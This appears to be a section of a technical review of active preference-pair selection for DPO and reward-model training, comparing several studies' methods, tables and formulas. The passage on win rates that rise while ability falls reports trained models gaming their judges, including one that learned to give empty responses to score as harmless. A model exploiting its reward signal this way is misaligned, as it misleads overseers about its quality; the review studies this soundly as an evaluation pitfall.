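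The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and a public dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. ADPO only chose which existing labels to reveal. For a passive baseline with a similar number of labels, Ji, He and Gu stopped ordinary DPO partway through the data. They measured accuracy on six standard benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

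| Training | Labels | Average of all six | TruthfulQA | Average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 60.7 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| DPO, all data | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 |

ADPO beat a full DPO run while using about half as many labels. But a DPO run stopped early achieved 96% of the full run's gain with slightly more than half the labels, without selecting which pairs to label. ADPO's lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, since its average on the other five benchmarks was slightly lower than that of either DPO run.

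Ji, He and Gu later repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning and three benchmarks. DPO averaged 62.8 with all 62,000 labels, and ADPO averaged 65.9 with 16,000. When they dropped the pairs the model was confident about instead of letting it label them, the average was 62.9 with 34,000 labels. Almost all of the improvement in score therefore came from the model's own labels, which agreed with the dataset's about three quarters of the time. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they say only that ADPO matches DPO with about half the labels. The selection rule may explain little of even that reduction, given how well DPO did when stopped early.

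### A score from the model's gradients

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, use a score that does fall as labels accumulate:

$$u(x,y_1,y_2) = \sqrt{(g_1-g_2)^\top V^{-1}(g_1-g_2)}$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two implicit rewards, the directions in which to move the model's parameters to raise each one. The matrix $V$ summarizes the pairs already chosen. The score uses Das and colleagues' formula with gradients in place of the model's internal representations, so it depends on how the model would learn from the pair.

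A full gradient has billions of entries, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for the LoRA parameters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. They then compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because a gradient's magnitude depends on the length of the response. This scaling improved results on long-form question answering but made little difference on summaries.

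The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs, and the selection rule chose 50. A reward model trained on human labels labelled the pairs. The main measure of success was the average reward that the reward model gave to responses on 100 prompts. The random baseline differed only in how it chose the 50 pairs.

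ActiveDPO generally led to higher rewards than random choice with the same number of labels. Lin and colleagues plot the results as curves but give no number for label efficiency. On Reddit summaries with Llama-2, the largest model, the methods' rewards had converged by the last round. Lin and colleagues say that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models and on noisy data.

They also tested the large-margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues. It did well on Gemma, but on Llama-2 it fell behind random choice after a good first round. Their explanation is that early margins are often wrong, so labels correct them, while a large margin later on usually means that the model already ranks the pair correctly. The average weight derived above fits this account, since it falls as $q$ rises.

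The best data also seems to depend on the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of example answers, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. This supports scoring pairs with the model being trained, though the result could be partly chance because there were only three datasets.

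### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, score whole prompts. Their score is cheap to compute but comes from a separate reward model $r_\phi$ instead of the language model's implicit reward. For $n$ sampled responses, it is

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_i)-r_\phi(x,y_j)\big)-\tfrac12\Big)^2$$

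The score is zero when all the responses are equally good and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when nearly every comparison has a clear winner. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

They trained separate models on the highest-scoring half of the prompts, a random half and the lowest-scoring half. The table gives length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0.

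| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest half beat the random half by 1.9 points on average. The order is the same in all four rows, so chance is a less likely explanation than the small gaps alone would suggest. But the reward model that chose the prompts also picked the winning and losing responses, and anyone with such a model can label every pair without human annotators. The experiment therefore shows which prompts are worth training on, but not how to reduce the number of labels needed.

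A further test used UltraFeedback's original labels, which the paper calls human although they came from GPT-4. Training on the tenth of prompts with the highest variance gave a score of 34.3, against 32.5 for the full dataset. The test had no random selection of the same size for comparison. A random tenth might have scored nearly as well, because the full-data run stopped improving well before the end, as DPO did in Ji, He and Gu's experiments.

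The theoretical argument for the score also has a gap. Guo, Li and colleagues state that the size of a DPO update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's variance under the implicit reward. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so the variance is also zero and the bound would rule out any update, yet DPO does make updates at that point. A second version of the bound, for the external reward model, adds error terms large enough to avoid this contradiction, but they also make the bound less useful for identifying the best prompts. The intuition that a model learns nothing from comparing identical responses doesn't depend on either bound.

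### *Random Is Hard to Beat*

In an April 2026 study, Oh and colleagues tested Muldrew's combined rule, which uses entropy and margin, on four newer models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

Every model first trained on good example answers, then went through 625 steps of online DPO with LoRA. Each step used 64 pairs, and each pair was used for four updates, which implies about 10,000 labels per run. The active and random arms had the same label budget and ran with three seeds each.

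The judges varied widely in quality. DeBERTa is a small, older reward model that Oh and colleagues included because it is easy to exploit. Skywork is a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, and Beaver is a 7-billion-parameter reward model for safety. Three sizes of GPT-5 served as high-quality judges. In each run, the judge that supplied the labels also measured the win rate against the starting model.

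Their results contain 27 comparisons between the two arms.

| Judge | Comparisons | Active had higher win rate | Random had higher win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Beaver | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 27 | 10 | 17 |

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, so the count is only a rough guide. The results with GPT-5 judges are clearer and favor random choice, which led by 3 to 19 points in all six comparisons. With the full GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B reached a win rate of 54.7% (standard deviation 0.1 points) under random choice and 49.0% (0.9 points) under active choice. The actively trained model was no better than the model it started from.

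Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random choice. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds on an H200 processor, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. Most of the extra time was spent generating and scoring candidates that the rule then discarded.

### Win rates that rise while ability falls

Oh and colleagues also measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. With DeBERTa as judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. They had learned to write text that the judge scored highly but no user would want. For example, a Llama model replied to a question about what naphthalene does by saying that Trump had won a fair election.

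A run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge shows the process step by step. The researchers checked 16 responses at each stage.

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 |

By the end, the model gave an empty response to every prompt, yet its win rate was above 70% because this judge rewards harmlessness and an empty response is harmless. A win rate from the judge that supplied the labels can therefore be very misleading, no matter how the experimenters chose the pairs.

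The clearest case for active selection comes from the same model and judge. On harmlessness prompts, benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points (standard deviation 15.90) under random choice and rose by 0.06 (standard deviation 0.36) under active choice. With only three seeds, a standard deviation as large as 15.90 is about what would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two hardly changed. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may prevent occasional collapses in fragile models, even though it doesn't raise win rates.

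The full set of results supports this only weakly. Random choice lost more than 9 points on average in six of the 27 settings, and active choice did so in three. If each of these losses reflects one or two bad runs, the difference could easily be luck. With Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa and UltraFeedback prompts, active choice lost 9.4 points on average while random choice gained 1.1.

Active selection might also preserve ability by changing the model less. With GPT-5-mini as judge on harmlessness prompts, it gave all three models higher benchmark accuracy but lower win rates than random selection did. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training, would show whether active selection offers a better trade-off between accuracy and win rate or just changes the model less.

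### Are on-policy responses already informative enough?

Oh and colleagues suggest that selecting pairs adds little because modern models start from strong pretraining. In their account, the models' own responses already make good training pairs, so a random pair provides most of the benefit of a selected one. This agrees with the prediction from bandit theory that gains shrink as base models improve, and with the SEA rerun, in which the benefit nearly vanished at 6.9 billion parameters.

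But the experiment doesn't test this explanation. It didn't try weaker starting models or off-policy responses under the same procedure, and it didn't measure how informative the pairs were. If random pairs were already good enough, active selection should have tied with random choice, but with GPT-5 judges it lost every time. There was also room for improvement, since random choice gave the 7-billion-parameter model a win rate of only 53–58% against its starting point.

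AERO's gains on recent models suggest that strong pretraining can't be the only reason for the null result. Lin and colleagues' results also support this, showing a gain on Qwen3-4B, a larger model from a family that Oh and colleagues tested.

The selection rule is another likely reason. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule, and it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem has many good answers, so its entropy stays high no matter how many labels the model has learned from. A margin can grow as the model becomes correctly certain about a pair. With either score, labels can keep going to cases where the model has little left to learn.

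Entropy in this form also grows with length because it is summed over the tokens of a response. A 200-token answer has four times the entropy of a 50-token answer with the same uncertainty per token. Unlike random choice, ranking prompts by this score favours those that call for long answers, so the model trains on a narrower range of prompts than it will face in the test.

The results may not apply to much larger models or to full fine-tuning, because all the models had at most 7 billion parameters and were trained with LoRA, which limits how far training can change them.

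### What an optimal rule would label

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* works out which pairs would be best to label if the goal is to rank every pair correctly. It represents each pair by a vector $z$ of differences between the two responses, and assumes that the true reward gap is $z^\top\theta^*$ for some unknown $\theta^*$. The best way to distribute labels is then the one that minimises

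$$\max_{z}\;\frac{\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}}{|z^\top\theta^*|}$$

where $H$ measures the information that the labels provide. The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's reward gap, and the denominator is the size of that gap. A pair needs labels when its uncertainty is large relative to its gap, because only then is the winner in doubt.

Four invented pairs show how this differs from the rules above. For simplicity, the estimated gap stands in for the true one.

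| Pair | Estimated gap | Uncertainty | Uncertainty divided by gap | Rule that would pick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | ±0.5 | 0.13 | Largest margin |
| B | 3.0 | ±2.0 | 0.67 | Greatest uncertainty, as in ActiveDPO |
| C | 0.1 | ±0.05 | 0.50 | Smallest margin, as in ADPO |
| D | 0.4 | ±0.6 | 1.50 | Optimal design |

Only D has an unknown winner. The first response is clearly better in A and B, and slightly but definitely better in C. The large-margin rule selects the pair whose winner is most certain for labeling, which helps explain why it does badly once the implicit rewards are fairly accurate.

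Labels on near-ties are also more informative. By the earlier formula for the variance of an estimated reward gap, a label on a tie provides more than five times as much information as a label on a pair with a gap of 3, other things being equal.

This design is optimal for ranking pairs, which isn't quite what a developer wants. Settling a near-tie can take many labels. A gap of 0.1 takes about 1,600 labels on a pair to establish at two standard errors, compared with about 20 for a gap of 1. Settling it also brings little benefit, because a model that gives the slightly worse response loses only 0.1. Like infomax, the design also uses labels to rank two poor responses.

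### Why the results disagree

The positive results come mostly from early in training. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, when the margin rule's lead on reviews had fallen from 6 points to 2. Lin and colleagues collected 50 labels per round, and on the largest model the methods' results had converged by the last round. Oh and colleagues' tables give results only from the end of training, after about 10,000 labels. They would show no benefit even if active selection had reached a given win rate with half as many labels early on and random choice had then caught up.

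Continual updating is a less likely cause. Muldrew and colleagues also tested a version that took one gradient step on each new batch instead of restarting training, and the margin rule still beat random choice on reviews across three seeds.

Late measurement can explain a tie between active selection and random choice, but not why active selection did worse than random choice with GPT-5 judges. That result fits better with a selection rule whose choices get worse as the implicit reward gets more accurate. ActiveDPO's score should be less affected, because it is lower for pairs that resemble those already labelled. Testing that score in the setting of Oh and colleagues, and measuring the win rate after every few hundred labels, would show whether the problem lies in the rule they tested or in active selection with strong models generally.

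## Selection rules compared on responses from many language models

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, while Melikidze and colleagues compared nine on the same candidate responses. Three rules from the bandit literature produced worse DPO training data than random choice. Two new rules designed to find large gaps in quality produced much better data.

### One candidate pool, nine rules

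The candidate responses came from 30 open-weight models in 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen3 model labelled them. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model estimated the rewards and their uncertainty, and the researchers updated the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

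| Rule | Pair it picks | Responses scored per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 4 |
| Best against worst | Highest- and lowest-scoring of all 30 | 30 |
| Large over small | Qwen3-32B's response as winner, Qwen3-0.6B's as loser | 0 |
| Infomax | Pair with the most uncertain win probability | 2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | 2 |
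| MaxMinLCB | Safest favourite and its most dangerous rival | 2 |
| DRTS | One response that could be the best, one that could be the worst | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | Pair whose quality gap could be the largest | 2 |

The last two rules are the new ones. DRTS, double reverse Thompson sampling, draws a plausible reward for every response and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB involves no random draws. If $\hat r_j$ is the estimated reward of response $j$ and $u_j$ its uncertainty, DeltaUCB picks the pair that maximises

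$$(\hat r_j + c\,u_j) - (\hat r_k - c\,u_k) = (\hat r_j - \hat r_k) + c\,(u_j + u_k)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. It therefore favours pairs with a large estimated gap, but uncertainty about either response also counts in a pair's favour.

The researchers used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The Tülu model generated none of the candidate responses, so fresh on-policy data can't explain any difference between the rules.

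### Results

The DPO columns show the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmarks cover school mathematics, following exact instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, and general chat (AlpacaEval 2.0). The last column shows the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores good answers above flawed ones.

| Rule | DPO, all four | DPO, without AlpacaEval | Reward model |
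|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.287 |
| Best against worst | 0.111 | 0.052 | 0.318 |
| Large over small | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.100 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.339 |

AlpacaEval dominates the four-benchmark average because its gains are much larger, but the new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, also clearly outperform random choice when it is excluded. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the gains averaged 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, somewhat below the figures in the table but more than twice the gain from random choice. On three other prompt collections, both rules gained between 0.088 and 0.114, random choice gained between 0.033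 and 0.052, and infomax and double Thompson sampling gained no more than 0.020.

Infomax and double Thompson sampling were effectively tied on DPO, since Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 as noise. On reward models, infomax was clearly better than double Thompson sampling for all four prompt collections. Pairing a large model with a small one came first on DPO and last on reward models. These differences fit bandit theory's prediction that the best rule depends on the goal, although DeltaUCB did well on both tests.

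Random choice is much harder to beat when the goal is to train a reward model. In the five-seed runs, the average reward-model gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as for random choice in the table. However, those runs may not have used the best settings for reward models.

Melikidze and colleagues also report that 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule gave better DPO results than 60,000 pairs chosen at random. They base their claim that one-sixth of the data is enough on this result. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset.

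This sixfold saving probably does not come from exploration. Always treating the 32-billion-parameter model's response as the winner needs no labels or uncertainty estimates, and it did at least as well with DPO. The ensemble helped by finding pairs much like the best-against-worst ones while sending the labeller only two responses instead of 30. A simpler rule, which was not among the nine compared, might have done this too by picking the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards and ignoring uncertainty.

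### Why DPO may learn more from a clear pair

The Bradley–Terry formula suggests one reason. The labeller picks the better response 55% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2, and 88% of the time when it is 2. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so a label on the near-tie provides more information about the reward gap. Infomax favours near-ties for the related reason that, close to 50–50, a given uncertainty about the rewards produces more uncertainty about which response wins.

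At the start of training, DPO instead pushes the labelled winner up and the loser down equally hard, however large the gap between them. If the better response wins with probability $p$, the average push in its favour is $p - 0.5$, which is 0.05 for the near-tie and 0.38 for the clear pair. The push also varies more from label to label on the near-tie, so it would take about 140 labels there to match the signal-to-noise ratio of one label on the clear pair.

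When one response in a pair is clearly better, labelling the pair may add almost nothing to the ensemble, which can already predict the winner. The language model may still learn a lot from the same comparison, because it is a separate model that trains only on the labelled pairs.

Random labels can't be the whole explanation here, because this labeller scored each response separately. Each response was rated from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average won. The same two responses therefore always got the same label, however close they were. The scores can still be wrong, and a small error is more likely to reverse the label when the gap is small. But even a correct label on a near-tie makes DPO lower the probability of a response almost as good as the winner.

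The average scores of the selected responses show how different the datasets were.

| Rule | Winner | Loser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| Large over small | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |
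| Best against worst | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 |

The three rules with the smallest gaps had the smallest DPO gains, and the four with the largest gaps had the largest gains. Among those four, a wider gap brought no further improvement. The losers under double Thompson sampling scored higher on average than the winners under random choice, so DPO was lowering the probability of very good responses. The problem with Infomax was that it mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict.

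Another test varied the pool of candidate models instead of the selection rule. DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.017 with only the 15 largest, and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. DRTS selects for gaps in quality between responses, so it needs a pool of models whose responses differ in quality.

### Low regret and poor training data

Double Thompson sampling selected responses close to the best available, which is the goal in bandit theory. The best response in the pool scored 4.93 on average, and the responses it selected averaged only 0.21 less. The shortfall was 0.88 for random choice and 1.57 for DRTS. A chatbot that used DRTS on live users would regularly show them one of the worst answers available, but with paid annotators that answer provides a useful contrast. In Liu and colleagues' SEA experiments, too, double Thompson sampling selected good responses but produced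 a poor final model.

Three differences can explain why the same rule did so well in the Gemini Nano experiment.

The candidates there all came from one small model, so the best were hard to identify. Good responses are easy to find when the candidates come from models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, because the large models write good responses for nearly every prompt.

The labels there trained only a reward model, which can benefit from learning which of two good responses is slightly better, whereas DPO trains the language model against the one labeled worse.

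The third difference is the test. The test in the Gemini Nano experiment depended on accuracy among the best responses, while RewardBench 2 includes many flawed answers. Pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling contain few flawed answers for a reward model to train on, which would explain why the rule did worse than random choice even on reward models.

The two studies also used different versions of the rule. Dwaracherla and colleagues sampled one head of the ensemble and used its rewards for every candidate. Melikidze and colleagues sampled each response's reward independently from a range around the ensemble's average, which discards the ensemble's information about how errors in the reward estimates are correlated across responses. This may have weakened the rule, but it probably matters less than the near-absence of bad responses.

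### Other training losses

The advantage of the new rules was much smaller with two other losses, IPO and SimPO. Tang and colleagues also used IPO. SimPO uses an average log-probability per token instead of a comparison with the reference model. The table shows average gains on the same four benchmarks.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
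| Best against worst | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Large over small | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

Random pairs with SimPO did better than any selection rule with DPO. DRTS still came first or tied for first when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO, but its lead over random choice fell from 0.081 to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.011 for IPO and 0.015 for SimPO, so the SimPO lead could be due to chance. Much of the change comes from AlpacaEval, where random pairs gained 0.077 with DPO and 0.496 with SimPO. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS kept a clear lead with IPO (0.064 against 0.027 for random choice) and a small one with SimPO (0.070 against 0.057). It also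 reached its best results with far fewer pairs than random choice needed.

Double Thompson sampling matched random choice with IPO, so its data was still usable for some kinds of training. This is possibly because the IPO runs used a weaker penalty than the DPO runs (0.01 compared with 0.1), which lets the model move further in response to a small contrast. But training on Infomax data with IPO reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 75.8% to 0.1%.

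### Pairing a large model with a small one

The new rules build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the difference in quality between two paired responses can improve a model even when neither response is better than what the model already writes.

The first test of this used a trivial property, the number of bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preference cut it to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

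One experiment on general ability used responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as winners and responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as losers. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on these pairs raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 dataset, which used responses from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the labeller, gave 63.0. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave 62.9, so they did not improve the average.

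Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The stronger teacher is a vector $\theta_c$, the weaker one $\theta_r$, and training moves the student along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

This difference points partly towards the correct answer whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. The teachers' errors can make the student worse, but in high dimensions they rarely align with the student's own errors. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

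Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The two pairings that made the Tülu model worse both matched the 72-billion-parameter model with another strong one, of 32 or 14 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good behaviour in these cases, which is also a plausible explanation for the poor results from double Thompson sampling's pairs.

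In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to mathematical reasoning. They took the losing responses from the same 3-billion-parameter model throughout and the winning responses from increasingly capable models. As the capability gap grew, scores on mathematics hardly changed, but scores on science and coding rose. They also ranked pairs by the gap in reasoning quality, and training on the top 5,000 pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500. This shortens training but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because a language model had to score the responses first.

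A fixed pair of models has a serious weakness, which Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) examine in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The winner always comes from the same model, so any habit of that model predicts the label. If the larger model has a stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a classifier that sees only this feature can pick the winner with accuracy

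$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For instance, if the larger model used bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, you could pick the winner from bullet points alone 75% of the time. More data from the same two models wouldn't reduce this bias.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a judged dataset with responses from many models, and it gained 4.8 points on average. When they kept the same prompts but used responses from single pairs of models, without a labeller, it lost 0.1 points. They also tested four other models using responses from nine generators, again without a labeller. This worked better than the average single pair for three of the four, but much less well than the judged dataset.

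Reliance on style would explain why large-over-small pairs produced such a poor reward model in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, but not why the same pairs did so well with DPO. AlpacaEval, which Curci and colleagues didn't use, accounts for only part of that success. Model size could matter too, since the strongest results for single pairs come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the models Curci and colleagues trained were smaller.

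### Best against worst

Large quality gaps also help when all the responses come from one model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 200 responses per prompt from the starting model and scored them with a reward model. As the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, the usual practice of training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses stopped helping and sometimes made the results worse.

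Xiao and colleagues then built 21 datasets by pairing responses at seven points in the reward distribution. The best results usually came from a winner about two standard deviations above the mean and a loser about two below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with this pair, about 3 points more than with the best and worst of the 200 responses. It scored 34.6% when the winner was two standard deviations above the mean and the loser was one above it. A wide gap helped a great deal, but the very worst response was a poor choice of loser. They suspect overfitting, because the best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but did not produce the best model.

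The quality of the winner matters as well as the gap. *AIR*, a 2025 analysis of preference datasets, found that pairs of high-scoring responses, such as 9 against 7, worked better than pairs of low-scoring ones with the same gap, such as 3 against 1. The theory in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports a similar conclusion, because DPO has no direct way to favour high-reward responses that are missing from its data. Geng and colleagues found that improving the winners helped little once they matched the level of the model being trained. The new rules meet both conditions, since their winners scored above 4.7.

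*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) seems to conflict with these results because it favours pairs with a small gap. But it measures the gap in the language model's own implicit reward, which can differ greatly from the gap in quality. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use both measures, choosing pairs whose gap under an external reward model is much larger than the language model's implicit gap. In such a pair, one response is clearly better and the language model has not yet learned to prefer it. However, the external gap depends on the reward model used, and *Less is More* (2025) shows that pairs with the widest gap under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another.

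### Choosing dissimilar responses

Responses of very different quality usually also differ in wording and content, so variety alone might explain some of the benefit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) test this in *REAL*, using a language model's internal representations to measure how similar two responses are. From several Reddit answers to each post, they selected answers in four ways: the most similar pair, the most dissimilar pair, a random pair, and the answers closest to the centres of two clusters. They then trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on each resulting set.

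The cluster-centre pairs worked best on the Reddit data. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where each prompt has only one pair, training on the most dissimilar pairs beat training on random or similar ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to fewer labelling errors, and estimate that annotation work could be cut by up to 65%. Their rule uses no reward estimates, so a selection method can beat random choice without measuring quality or uncertainty.

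Dissimilar responses can also differ in ways unrelated to quality, the problem Curci and colleagues found with single pairs of models. *DCRM* (2025) therefore proposes a score that rises with the quality gap between two responses and falls with their other differences. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses variety to keep the trained model's responses from becoming too alike. It pairs the most unusual of the good responses with the least unusual of the bad ones.

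None of Melikidze and colleagues' nine rules is based on dissimilarity alone. Testing such a rule on the same pool would show how much of the advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB comes from estimating quality and how much comes from avoiding nearly identical pairs.

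## How simulated labels, tuning and cost affect the measured gains

Researchers measured nearly all of these gains with simulated labellers, because comparing many methods takes more labels than anyone would pay people to give. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 labels, at five minutes per comparison, would take one person over four years of full-time work. Simulated labels are simpler than human ones and cost almost nothing, so a saving measured with them may not carry over to a project with paid annotators.

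### One model as labeller and judge

Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues both simulate every label with the Bradley–Terry model, which the theorems about exploration also assume. If their experiments agree with the theory, that is no evidence that people's preferences fit it. The assumption also helps the ensembles because their reward models have the right form for these labels, so more labels should bring the heads closer to the correct answer as well as to each other.

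In both experiments, the simulator that gives the labels also computes the win rate, so a method gets credit for any response that the simulator overrates. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator agrees with human choices about 75% of the time on held-out data. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human choices, but some is probably simulator error.

These errors may not cancel out, even though every method faces the same simulator, because double Thompson sampling selects high-scoring responses for labelling, and the simulator is most likely to have overrated those. An active method could therefore learn the simulator's errors sooner than a passive one and outperform it partly for that reason. In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues trained a model that won most of its comparisons by giving empty responses.

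Testing models with something other than the labeller, such as the benchmarks Melikidze and colleagues used, reduces this problem. They also found that a labeller's higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee better labels. A Skywork reward model scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2, but in early experiments, models fine-tuned on its labels were much worse. The judge they chose agreed with human raters on 62.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons.

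### How noisy the labels are

Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator gives the same label twice for a pair about 62% of the time. If the favoured response wins with probability $p$, two labels match when it wins both times or loses both times:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.62 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2\times 0.62-1}}{2} \approx 0.745$$

On such a pair, the favoured response wins about 75% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 1.1. But the match rate has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across pairs and can't fall below 50%, so many pairs must be close to coin flips while others have a fairly clear favourite. Allowing for this spread, the favoured response wins between 66% and 75% of the time on average.

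Melo and colleagues report that human labellers agree with each other on 60–75% of pairs in comparable datasets. By the same formula, this means the favoured response wins 72–85% of comparisons. The simulator's labels are therefore about as noisy as those of human labellers with relatively low agreement. By contrast, the main SEA experiments of Liu and colleagues use noiseless labels.

The simulator is less realistic about why labels disagree. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute most of the noise to differences between raters, since one person would rarely contradict themselves about the same pair. But in their simulator, labels for a pair are split close to 50–50 only when the two responses are about equally good. Real raters can also split evenly when half strongly prefer a short answer and half a detailed one.

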